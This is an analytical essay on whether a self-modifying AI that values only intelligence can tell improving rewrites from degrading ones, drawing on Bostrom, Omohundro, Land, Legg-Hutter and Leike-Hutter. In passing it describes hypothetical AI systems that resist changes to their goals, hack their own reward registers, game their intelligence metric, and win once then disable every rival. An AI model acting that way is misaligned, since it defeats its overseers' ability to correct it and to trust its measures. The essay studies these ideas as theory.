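# Whether an optimiser that values only intelligence can judge what makes it less intelligent

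## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A self-modifying system is a machine or program that can change its own workings, and it needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones. In most writing on the subject, the system has an outside purpose, such as winning at chess, and that purpose is the standard for judging each change. The case is stranger when the system's only purpose is to be more intelligent.

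Suppose an optimiser that values only intelligence scores 0.8 on a test of planning and 0.5 on a test of recall, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It finds a change to its own code that would raise its planning score to 0.9 and lower its recall score to 0.3. Should it make the change?

The system should accept the change if it makes it more intelligent, but that depends on how much planning and recall each count towards intelligence, which the instruction "be more intelligent" doesn't specify. If intelligence is the plain average of the two scores, the change lowers it from 0.65 to 0.6, and the system should refuse. If planning counts for three quarters and recall for one quarter, the change raises it from 0.725 to 0.75, and the system should accept. The answer switches from refuse to accept when planning's weight passes two thirds. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality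 and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, avoids weights by counting an agent as more intelligent only if it gains on at least one dimension of intelligence and loses on none. This cautious rule doesn't rank the system before and after the change, because the system gains on one dimension and loses on the other.

### Goals, utility and rewrites

An optimiser is a system that chooses among actions by how well their expected results satisfy some standard. A terminal goal, also called a final goal or final value, is something it pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps with another goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, points out in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) that English uses "want" for both. A man can say that he wants to save his sister's life and that he wants to give her penicillin.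 If he learned that penicillin would kill her, he would no longer want to give it to her, but he would still want to save her life.

A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher being better by the system's own standard. In Yudkowsky's example the outcome "sister lives" gets 1 and "sister dies" gets 0. She has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. The expected utility of an action is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability given that action, added up over all the outcomes:

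EU(action) = Σ U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

So giving penicillin scores 0.9, withholding it scores 0.3, and the optimiser gives it. The utility function has no entry for penicillin. Penicillin's value comes entirely from the probabilities, so it changes if the facts about penicillin change. A terminal goal's value can't be derived from the facts in this way. Somebody has to write the goal into the utility function by specifying exactly which outcomes get the high numbers.

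Scoring intelligence with a single number keeps an optimiser's preferences from running in a circle. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro illustrates the problem in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving between them, burning fuel and never ending up better off by their own standards. A system with an inconsistent standard for intelligence could do the same with its code, trading recall for planning and then planning for recall, and gain nothing.

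A self-modification, or rewrite, is a change that a system makes to its own program, hardware or goals. The title of a 2016 paper by Everitt, Filan and colleagues, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, distinguishes changes to a system's policy (the rule by which it picks actions) from changes to its utility function. The planning-and-recall rewrite seems to change only the policy. The successor is the system that exists after a rewrite, or a new system that the old one builds. A degrading change is a self-modification after which the system scores lower on whatever measure of intelligence is in use. The planning-and-recall rewrite is a degrading change if the measure is the plain average, but not if planning gets three quarters of the weight.

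### What a paperclip maximiser can do

The standard example in this literature is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose one terminal goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. If it is offered the same rewrite, it needs no theory of intelligence to decide. It predicts how many paperclips will exist if it accepts and if it refuses, and chooses the option with more. If its factory runs on long production schedules and a database holds all the stock records, better planning is probably worth the lost recall. If it has to remember the quirks of a thousand suppliers, it probably isn't. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the maximiser's test for new code in the same way. How many paperclips will result from running the code is a question of fact, and the maximiser never has to consider whether the code is "justified"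 in some further sense.

This standard is sturdy enough to judge even its own replacement. Häggström imagines a superintelligent paperclip maximiser that considers switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. To decide, it needs a criterion for what makes one goal better than another. The only criterion it has is paperclips, so it works out which of the two goals would lead to more of them, and it nearly always keeps the goal it has. Häggström's exception is a kind of kidnapping. A stronger AI threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it comes across, unless the maximiser adopts the new goal. In return it offers to build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser does the sum and gives up its goal, because giving it up yields more paperclips. (Häggström adds that this works under the two classical theories of rational choice, and seems to fail under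 a newer one whose supporters want agents to be immune to blackmail.)

An intelligence-only optimiser, whose single terminal goal is intelligence, can follow the same procedure and compare how much intelligence each option leads to. But researchers usually define intelligence as something like the ability to achieve goals. With no separate objects to count, the optimiser has to work out which option leaves it better able to improve its ability to achieve goals, when its only goal is that same ability.

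The rewrite would also change what the system is trying to measure. When a paperclip maximiser edits its planning code, it changes how it pursues paperclips but not what counts as a paperclip. When an intelligence-only optimiser does the same, it changes its intelligence, which is both the tool it uses and the goal it pursues.

The designers could tell the optimiser to maximise its two test scores. That would give it something to count, but it could raise the scores without becoming more intelligent. Omohundro describes a similar problem in a chess robot with an internal register that records how many games it has won. If its utility function rewards a big number in that register, the robot can increase the number directly without playing chess. He proposes defining utility by what should happen in the world, which for chess means winning games. The equivalent for intelligence is much less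 clear. He also mentions a utility function that refers to itself by rewarding the total time for which the utility function stored inside the system has the value zero. The system can best satisfy this function by rewriting it. Omohundro calls the case obscure and doubts that anyone would want to build such a system, but the intelligence-only optimiser is a similar and less artificial case.

### Whether any goal can go with any intelligence

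Most of this debate starts from the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant system might care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach. By intelligence Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning", and the thesis depends on this narrow sense. Someone who doesn't care at all about pain on future Tuesdays, to use Derek Parfit's example, may be unreasonable in some deeper way but can still be excellent at working out how to get what they want. Nick Land, a philosopher who holds that intelligence is the only final value, rejects the thesis.

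Defenders of the thesis have mostly avoided the question of whether it covers the goal "be more intelligent". Bostrom concedes that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, assume that the words "more or less" in the thesis are meant to allow for such paradoxes. Arbital limits the thesis to goals about results, which excludes goals that demand a particular way of thinking. Stuart Armstrong writes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally, and he defends a restricted version that excludes every goal that refers to the agent's own intelligence.

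Armstrong's main argument for the restriction seems narrower than the restriction itself. He argues that an agent that wants to be less efficient won't stay intelligent, and that it's hard to see how it became intelligent. Neither point applies to an agent that wants to be more intelligent, which should, if anything, be unusually good at staying intelligent. His other example, an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement for a more intelligent version of itself, is closer to this case. A Gödel statement for a reasoning system is, roughly, a true sentence that the system cannot prove, so each gain in intelligence changes the statement the agent has to prove. Part of the dispute is whether the goal "be more intelligent" also changes in this way.

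So the usual defences of orthogonality don't settle whether an intelligence-only optimiser is possible. An online essay, *Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis*, goes further, arguing that an agent that is part of its own world runs into circular references, which limit the goals it can have at high intelligence. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2019) treats contradictions from self-reference as one of four challenges to the standard theory, and judges all four far from conclusive.

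The question is difficult partly because "intelligence" has more than one meaning. Bostrom uses it in an instrumental sense, for skill at choosing means to ends. Müller and Cannon contrast this with general intelligence, the whole range of human abilities, which they take to include reflecting on goals and revising them. In that broader sense, an optimiser that values only intelligence might reflect on its goal and give it up. Häggström replies that he would struggle to name any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. If he is right, the question becomes harder, because the system values being good at choosing means but has no end for those means to serve.

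### Why intelligence is usually a means

For nearly every other goal, intelligence is valuable as a means. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that goal-seeking systems of almost any design will tend to improve themselves. He called this and similar tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. If a chess program finds a faster algorithm or a better way of learning, it plays better chess in every later game. But a rewrite that slightly alters its goals does harm for just as long, judged by its current goals, so the program also has reason to be careful. Omohundro therefore expects such systems to study themselves closely before they change anything, clarify their goals, and protect their utility functions.

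Bostrom includes self-improvement in what he calls instrumental convergence, the idea that a few intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. But he allows for exceptions. An agent that can get reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own, and it may prefer to have less if thinking takes time or storage. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, cements itself in place, and then digests part of its own brain. By contrast, he says an agent with nearly unlimited goals and a real chance of becoming the first superintelligence would value cognitive enhancement very highly.

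In all of these cases, the final goal determines how much each mental ability is worth. A paperclip maximiser can work out how much recall to give up for slightly better planning, because it values both by the paperclips they produce. It also knows to stop improving when the next improvement would lead to fewer paperclips overall. An optimiser that values only intelligence has no such way to compare abilities or decide when to stop. It would make improvements that are useless for anything else, which Bostrom sees no general reason for an agent to do. It would also have no reason to give up part of its brain, as the sea squirt does, except in exchange for more intelligence of some other sort.

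A recent objection to Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument doesn't apply to the intelligence-only optimiser. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out that something can be useful for most goals without most agents pursuing it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about fairness and other people. He is disputing the claim that AI systems will seek power, but his point also applies to self-improvement, because agents usually have several goals that limit one another. The intelligence-only optimiser has one goal by definition, so it clearly has a motive to improve itself, but it's unclear what would count as an improvement.

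### Three questions in one

The planning-and-recall rewrite raises three questions, and it is easy to answer one of them and believe that the others have gone away.

The standard may have no content. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and the only goal is intelligence, then "accept" and "refuse" may fit the instruction equally well, and the system would have no more reason to do one than the other. But some circular definitions still give a definite answer, and this one may too. A designer could also use a list of outside tasks to determine how much planning and recall are worth. The standard would then have content, but the system might no longer value only intelligence.

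Even if the standard has content, we still have to decide whose version of it counts. Suppose the system gives planning and recall equal weight today, but the rewrite has the side effect of producing a successor that gives planning three quarters of the weight. By today's weights, the rewrite lowers the system's score from 0.65 to 0.6, while by the successor's weights it raises the score from 0.725 to 0.75. The two disagree about whether the rewrite was a loss, though neither has made a mistake in arithmetic. Häggström's paperclip maximiser settles such conflicts by keeping its current goal. That answer is harder to accept here, because a more intelligent successor might also have a better grasp of what intelligence is.

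Another issue is whether the system can get the answer right. Even when the weights are fixed and everyone agrees on them, the figures 0.9 and 0.3 are forecasts. A planner that scores 0.8 has to predict how a different planner will perform, using the same abilities it hopes to improve. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, raises this problem through an imaginary agent named Emmy, who keeps finding new ways to improve herself. The problem is how she can be sure that she makes only changes that actually help and don't damage her original goals. An agent with a different goal, such as a paperclip maximiser, would face the same difficulty, since it also has to forecast what a changed version of itself would do.

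## The case for intelligence as the only final value

Nick Land believes that any mind that keeps beating its competitors ends up valuing only intelligence, and that the paperclip maximiser is the unusual case. He argued for this in blog posts in the 2010s, the central one being *Against Orthogonality*. The blogger Malcolm Pollack quotes its main steps and replies to them in *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017).

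### How means become ends

Land starts from the drives Omohundro described, which include self-preservation, efficiency, creativity and the gathering of resources. Omohundro treats these drives as means, but Land thinks they "exhaust the domain of real purposes", so there is nothing higher for them to serve. He argues that nature "has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value", where hypertrophy means overgrowth. For example, early humans who enjoyed sweet food took in more calories and left more children, and their descendants enjoy sweetness for its own sake, even when they are trying to lose weight.

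Land ranks intelligence highest among the drives because it improves all the others. He also claims that a system that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent will outcompete any system that uses it for anything else, so in the long run only self-improving systems will be left.

Pollack finds the claim about natural history plausible. Altruism, justice and loyalty may all have spread because they helped our ancestors to pass on their genes. But he objects to Land's further claim that looking for purposes outside nature has no prospect of success, calling it a statement of faith. He adds that if Land is right about nature, no purpose ranks above the ones that creatures happen to have. Pollack may then choose whichever he likes, and he suggests the health and happiness of human societies, or loving his neighbour. Naturalism on its own is no reason to rank intelligence above either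 of these.

The evolutionary history also weakens Land's argument. If he is right, evolution has repeatedly turned means into ends, and most of those ends aren't intelligence. People who learn why they evolved to enjoy sweetness still enjoy it. A goal can begin as a means and become a final goal, so the origin of our values doesn't show that the drives are the only real purposes. Land needs the claim about competition to rule out the other purposes.

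He has a second line of argument, about what thinking requires. In *Stupid Monsters* he doubts that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, because an advanced mind acts on itself whenever it thinks, and so would examine its goals as well as its methods. Such a mind must want to think. Land's name for this drive, when nothing else overrules it, is the will-to-think. In the essay of that name he asks, "Is there anything we trust above intelligence" as a guide to doing the right thing, and answers no. (He presses the point with a pill that would make Gandhi far more intelligent and might change his values in ways he can't foresee.)

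The AI researcher Jessica Taylor, who is sympathetic to Land but thinks him overconfident, gives a more moderate reading, in which a system won't become very intelligent if another drive keeps stopping it from thinking, but thinking doesn't have to be its final goal. A paperclip maximiser might spend nearly the whole life of the universe improving itself and make its paperclips only at the end. Taylor considers this an edge case, a will-to-think with a limit. She also sees no conflict between the will-to-think and ordinary wishes, such as wanting friends, as long as those wishes give a mind reasons to think. She holds more generally that goals are neither independent of intelligence nor determined by it, a view she calls the obliqueness thesis.

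### Intelligence as a local reduction of entropy

The usual definition of intelligence mentions goals, but Land's own account uses entropy instead, which is roughly a measure of how disordered a physical system is. Total entropy tends to rise, but it can fall in one place if it rises by at least as much elsewhere. Land calls the local fall extropy, and says it is "what it is for something to work".

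On this account, intelligence uses feedback to guide behaviour so that it produces extropy. A system acts, detects the result and corrects itself. A simple example is a refrigerator with a thermostat. When the sensor detects warmth, the motor pumps heat out, and the food stays cold while the kitchen gets slightly warmer. But a thermostat only holds a temperature steady, and Land is more interested in feedback where each gain makes the next one easier.

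A physical measure of intelligence would let the intelligence-only optimiser compare two rewrites without first specifying its goals. The raw amount of entropy removed can't be that measure, because an ice factory would then count as extremely intelligent. Freezing a kilogram of water lowers its entropy by about 1,200 joules per kelvin, or about 10<sup>26</sup> bits, which is far more than all the data people have ever stored. Somebody has to specify which reductions in entropy matter and how to score the feedback that produces them. Land gives no formula for either, so the optimiser can't use his account to decide whether to give up recall for better planning.

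In *Intelligence and the Good*, Land argues that, from the standpoint of a system trying to become more intelligent, more intelligence is simply better than less. People who notice their own stupidity can learn to live with it or look for a way out, and Land counts even the "dimmest, most confused struggle" towards intelligence as good, because it improves whoever is struggling. Whether this would persuade anyone who doesn't already value intelligence is a separate dispute. For an optimiser that values only intelligence, Land's claim is true but of little practical use. The optimiser can use it to rank a score of 0.75 above one of 0.725, but not to justify making planning three quarters of the score.

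### The argument from selection

The most careful recent version of the case is *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay of 30 April 2026, which relies mainly on competition. Its author divides the orthogonality thesis into two claims. The author accepts logical orthogonality, the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximiser exists somewhere among all possible minds, but rejects empirical orthogonality. This second claim is that such a goal would plausibly survive realistic training, self-modification and competition through to the end of runaway self-improvement. The argument gives no reassurance about human survival, since the author grants that a superintelligence could understand human morality perfectly and not care about it.

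The main argument is that a narrow goal takes a lot of work to keep. To beat its rivals, a paperclip maximiser has to learn a great deal of physics, economics and strategy, and its picture of the world will change several times as it learns. Through these changes it has to preserve the idea of a paperclip, a human-scale object made of bent wire. If it comes to describe the world in terms of particles and fields, it has to keep working out which arrangements of them count as paperclips. It also has to keep paperclips as its final goal after discovering that the goal came from an accident of training, and refuse any rewrite that would make its motives more adaptable. Meanwhile it has to hold off rivals that aim directly at general ability and, on the author's account, do not have this extra work.

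The argument depends heavily on how much the paperclip maximiser slows its growth by working to preserve its goal. The essay gives no figure for this, and nobody has measured it. If the slowdown is 1 per cent, the maximiser doubles in size ninety-nine times while a rival doubles a hundred times, and it ends up half as large. This is a modest handicap for such an enormous expansion, since a hundred doublings would take something from one kilogram to more than half the mass of the Sun. If the slowdown is 10 per cent, the maximiser ends up about a thousandth of its rival's size and has probably lost.

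The intelligence-only optimiser would also have to work to keep its goal fixed, because "intelligence" is a human-scale idea like "paperclip", and a much vaguer one. It would have to preserve that idea through every change in its picture of the world, including its picture of minds. It could avoid this work by letting the meaning of the word drift towards whatever helps it win, but then it would have only a record of what had won so far and no standard of intelligence.

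The author also argues that intelligence is a special kind of adaptation. A claw or a shell solves the problems of one way of life, whereas intelligence helps a creature adapt to any of them. In humans, for example, evolution produced an urge to explore the next valley and a taste for status, and with enough intelligence these grew into rockets, Antarctic expeditions and category theory. The author presents this as weak evidence, and it supports Land's conclusion less than it supports the claim that goals change. Human goals did grow beyond their original targets, but in many directions. The essay's examples include monasteries, animal welfare and an interest in fictional characters, none of which looks like a step towards wanting only intelligence.

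To the author's credit, the essay lists findings that would count against it:

- increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world
- self-modifying systems protect whatever goals they inherited, without drifting towards keeping more options open
- agents that aim at intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow targets in complex environments
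- reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals, in humans or in AIs
- a single system locks in a narrow goal before competition can act on it

The author says the last of these would make the view "much less comforting", even if the view held in the long run. One reader who thought the argument sounded right still had trouble making it concrete enough to bet on. The contest between agents shows why, since an experimenter running it would have to build an agent that aims at intelligence, which requires a measure of intelligence.

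### Whether a system has to want intelligence for its own sake

A paperclip maximiser doesn't need to value intelligence as an end to become intelligent. It can do science and collect computing power now, and make paperclips later. Competition acts on what systems do, so if the maximiser studies, expands and defends itself exactly as an intelligence-only optimiser would, competition can't favour one over the other, except through the resources needed to preserve the goal. Taylor expects the two to behave alike for a very long time. She thinks even a paperclip maximiser and an AI devoted to human values would agree on most priorities for roughly a million years, and would disagree only over what to do with the resources afterwards.

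*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* anticipates this reply and calls it fair. It answers that competition also tests whether a system's motives stay coherent when it reflects on itself and meets things it never expected. That is a reasonable test, but the essay doesn't show that the paperclip maximiser would fail it. The essay finds it hard to believe that a mind could be reflective enough to conquer the world and never notice that its goal is a leftover from training. But the maximiser could notice this and keep its goal. Häggström's maximiser judges every proposed goal by how many paperclips it would lead to, and learning where its present goal came from doesn't change that number.

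Even if competition favours systems that want intelligence for its own sake, those systems may want other things too. Some goals require a mind that keeps growing. Two friends who hope to enjoy each other's company for ever, for example, have a reason to go on learning, because otherwise they will run out of things to say. A system that valued both friendship and intelligence would fall behind a pure intelligence-seeker only where the two goals conflicted, and perhaps not by much. Land's conclusion that intelligence is the only final value holds only if competition is fierce enough to penalise even the smallest diversion from pursuing it.

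This claim seems to merit more doubt than Land gives it, because thinking uses energy, whether in a brain or a data centre. Selection therefore works against any intelligence that uses more resources than it helps to gain, including intelligence that a system acquires purely because it values intelligence. A paperclip maximiser would stop once more thinking no longer helped it to win, but an intelligence-only optimiser might continue, and could then lose to a rival that used less energy on thinking.

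### Competition as a judge outside the system

Land offers a way to tell a good rewrite from a degrading one. In *Will-to-Think* he imagines some people deciding to think and others refusing, and says the relevant question is "Who's going to win?" He similarly thinks that the failure of a scientific theory can't ultimately be a matter of agreement. Applied to self-modification, this means that a change is degrading if the successor loses to its rivals, regardless of how the system rates its own intelligence.

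This test has the advantage of not being circular, because whether a system still exists is a fact about the world, as the number of paperclips is. But the same rewrite can count as an improvement against some rivals and as degrading against others, even though the successor is the same program. The system with better planning and worse recall would probably do well against rivals who change their tactics every day, but if its rivals keep repeating a few old tricks, forgetting those tricks might ruin it.

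The test also gives its result only after the change, when a system that chose badly may no longer exist. To use it in advance, the optimiser would have to predict which version of itself is more likely to survive and choose that one. This would give it a clear standard, survival, but it would then value intelligence only as a means, which is the position Land set out to refute.

Something can survive without being intelligent, as Bostrom's sea squirt does. A commenter under *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* gives the example of ants, which are enormously successful because they fit their surroundings so closely. Ants evolve slowly, but small programs could copy themselves using almost no resources and take useful mechanisms from one another far more reliably than DNA allows. The commenter suggests that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might then beat a few very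 clever ones.

The essay replies that ants aren't competing with us to rule the far future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This may well be true of ants, but it is less convincing for programs that mutate in seconds. The reply also changes the meaning of winning from surviving and multiplying to controlling everything else. Counting only control as winning is a choice, and a different choice would have produced a different winner.

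A small calculation shows how the two standards can conflict inside a single system. Suppose it has to choose between a bold rewrite and a cautious one. The bold rewrite would give it an intelligence score of 0.8 and a 0.6 chance of surviving the next round of competition. The cautious one would give it a score of 0.5 and a 0.9 chance. If a dead system scores zero, the expected scores are

bold: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

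cautious: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

An optimiser that looks one round ahead picks the bold rewrite. If a thousand such systems face the same odds for ten rounds, about 6 will be left, compared with about 350 of a thousand cautious ones, so the less intelligent design is more likely to survive the competition.

A more far-sighted optimiser, which adds up its expected scores over all ten rounds, would avoid this mistake. Its expected total is about 2.9 with the cautious rewrite and about 1.2 with the bold one, so it would also be cautious. But it survives by being less intelligent in every round than it could have been. An observer who measured intelligence by survival would wrongly rank the 0.5 system above the 0.8 system, even though the 0.8 system does better on the score both were trying to raise.

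Land could reply that the score is wrong, and that whatever survives is by definition the more intelligent. Then "intelligence wins" would be true whatever happened, even if bacteria took over the world. If intelligence means more than survival, "intelligence wins" is a prediction that could fail, and winning is only evidence of intelligence. That evidence may often be good, since a system that keeps beating varied rivals at varied tasks is probably intelligent by most measures. A single victory is much weaker evidence, because it may come from luck, a head start or more hardware.

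Competition also works as a test of intelligence only while it continues. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that it might end, and calls this possibility the real crux. A system with a foolish goal might need to win only once, because it could then disable every possible rival. The paper argues that staying in control for ever is itself a hard problem, because the system has to repair itself, police its own descendants and prepare for threats it can't fully model. Those are good reasons for the system to remain intelligent enough to keep control, but it could still use its remaining resources to make paperclips. If an intelligence-only optimiser won instead, it would have no rivals to test its next rewrite of itself against, and would need some other way to measure whether the rewrite had made it more intelligent.

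## What an intelligence score has to specify

The best-known attempt to turn "more intelligent" into a number is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They compared psychologists' definitions and drew out a common idea, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they then wrote as a formula. An optimiser that adopted the formula would have a definite verdict on every rewrite of itself, but the verdict would depend on a technical choice made beforehand.

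### Legg and Hutter's formula

In their set-up, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this pattern. Their example is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two coins will land heads and keeps the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best plan is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If they are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

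The intelligence of an agent π, written Υ(π), is

Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

The letter μ stands for an environment, and the sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. Legg and Hutter include only environments where the total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1. If the coin game gives a reward of 1/2 for a correct guess in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on, an agent that always guesses one head has a V of 0.5 with fair coins.

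K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, whereas a long random string usually has no program much shorter than itself. The factor 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the environment's weight in the total, and each extra bit of program length halves that weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth.

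The weights have to be unequal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, citing Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. An intelligent person continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The appeal does seem to leave a gap. Even if simple theories are the best guesses about an unknown world, a mind that does well in simple worlds isn't necessarily more intelligent than one that does well in complicated ones.

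On this measure, a change is degrading if it leaves the successor with a lower Υ. Simple environments carry so much weight that a tiny loss in one can outweigh large gains in more complex ones. Suppose a rewrite adds 0.1 to V in each of ten environments with 30-bit programs, and takes 0.001 from V in one environment with a 10-bit program. The resulting loss in Υ is about a thousand times as large as the gain, so the rewrite is degrading.

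Specialists do badly for a similar reason. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, earns a lot of reward at chess, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue is useless at everything else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic agent that keeps a table of which actions have paid off and usually repeats the best one. A rewrite that turned a mediocre all-rounder into a chess champion that could do nothing else would therefore be degrading.

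Each environment's reward defines a goal, so the formula averages over many possible goals and doesn't need to specify the system's own goal.

### How two bits can reverse the verdict

To score the planning-and-recall rewrite, suppose that there are only two environments, a planning game and a recall game, and that V in each is the system's test score. We can rescale the weights so that they add up to 1, since this doesn't affect which version comes out ahead. If planning has a weight of 0.7 and recall 0.3, the totals are

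before: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71

after: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72

and the system should accept. As before, the verdict flips at a planning weight of two thirds.

The formula derives the weights from the lengths of the two programs. If the programs are equally long, the games count equally and the system refuses the rewrite. If the planning game's program is one bit shorter, planning counts twice as much as recall, which gives it exactly two thirds of the weight, and the rewrite leaves the score unchanged. If it is two bits shorter, planning gets four fifths of the weight, the rewrite raises the score from 0.74 to 0.78, and the system accepts it. Programs for realistic games run to thousands of bits, so two bits is a tiny difference.

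The length of a program also depends on the computer that runs it. A maze game needs only a short program on a machine with a built-in instruction for drawing mazes, but a longer one on a machine that needs the whole procedure spelled out. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore always relative to a reference machine, an idealised computer that somebody chose in advance.

Legg and Hutter know this, and give the standard defence that any such machine can imitate any other with a translator program, so changing the machine adds at most the translator's length to any description. They expect this length to be small for reasonable machines. But each extra bit in K halves an environment's weight, so even a 20-bit translator, which is very short, could change the weight by a factor of about a million.

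### What Leike and Hutter proved

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later helped to show how serious this problem is. It keeps the basic formula and examines what happens when the weights change, though it uses a slightly larger class of environments and discounts later rewards. The weights can be any that a reference machine could produce, provided that every environment has a positive weight and the total is no more than 1.

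Their results concern AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward under a given weighting. AIXI has the highest possible intelligence score on its own weighting, though no computer could run it. For any number ε above zero, however small, they prove that

- for any weighting, there is a second weighting such that the AIXI built for the second scores within ε of the lowest possible score on the first
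- for any AIXI, there is a weighting on which it scores at most ε, even though the best possible score is at least 1 − ε
- for any policy that a computer can carry out, there is a weighting on which that policy scores within ε of the best possible score.

The proof of the second result uses an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 for ever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever. If this environment gets 99 per cent of the weight and all environments share the remaining 1 per cent in the old proportions, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.99.

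The third result covers even the policy of doing nothing. Its proof uses what Leike and Hutter call a dogmatic prior, which includes an environment that looks normal as long as the agent follows the chosen policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. An agent that follows the policy never sees evidence that departing would be safe. If this environment has nearly all the weight, the agent has almost nothing to gain by departing, so doing nothing comes close to the highest possible intelligence.

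The same method works on rewrites. Suppose two versions of a system act differently in some situation while rewards are still available. An environment can lead both versions to that situation, then reward one forever and punish the other. If the reference machine gives this environment enough weight, the rewrite counts as an improvement when the new version is rewarded and as a degradation when the rewards are swapped. So for practically any rewrite that changes behaviour, there are reference machines that rank the two versions in opposite orders.

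Häggström's cautious rule needs no weights, because it counts a change as an improvement only if the system gets better on at least one dimension of intelligence and worse on none. But Leike and Hutter show that the rule doesn't help if the dimensions are all the computable environments. For anything a policy does, some environment rewards it and punishes the alternative. So no policy can do better than another in some environments without doing worse in others, and the rule can't rank a brilliant system above one that does nothing.

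Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind these weightings are unnatural, and hope that their results will guide a search for natural ones. One possible test is to require a short translator between the chosen machine and an ordinary one, but this would still admit some of the rigged machines. For an ε of 0.001, the rigged machine in the dogmatic construction needs at most 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine. In the other direction, the translator has to include a description of the favoured policy, which is very short if the policy is to do nothing. The test also requires someone to choose the ordinary machine used for comparison. Leike and Hutter mention an earlier attempt by Markus Müller to find a natural machine by averaging over how easily machines imitate one another, which failed because no stable average exists.

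Despite these theorems, the standard has content once somebody fixes the reference machine. Every agent then has exactly one score, and the planning-and-recall rewrite either raises it or doesn't. But the choice of machine has to come from outside the optimiser, because the third result implies that an optimiser free to choose it could get very close to a perfect score without improving.

Even with the machine fixed, the optimiser couldn't calculate its own score exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only asymptotically computable, which roughly means that longer calculations approach the true value without any way to confirm that they have reached it. A practical test has to sample environments, and detecting a small difference takes many samples. If every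 environment were a game to win or lose, the optimiser would have to play about 16,000 games with each version to distinguish 0.71 from 0.72 with reasonable confidence.

### Prediction as a yardstick

Prediction depends much less on the reference machine than action does. Leike and Hutter point out that when an ideal predictor forecasts a sequence that follows a computable rule, changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. The predictor is given the right answer after every guess, so it can correct a bad starting point, whereas an agent doesn't learn the result of an action it never tries. This suggests a simpler way to measure intelligence, by how well a system predicts things it hasn't seen before.

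AI companies argued over a measure of this kind in November and December 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their language models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in unseen text. He argued that modern AI mostly harnesses the intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor. Under his proposal, developers would agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and wouldn't cross them until they could understand and monitor their models better. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the plan, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. On 30 November, he and his co-founder Greg Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

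OpenAI's figures are logarithms of perplexity, and lower is better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and says models began to consistently solve long-standing open problems in mathematics at around 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the models at 0.76. The test text was a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, so somebody still had to choose what the models should predict.

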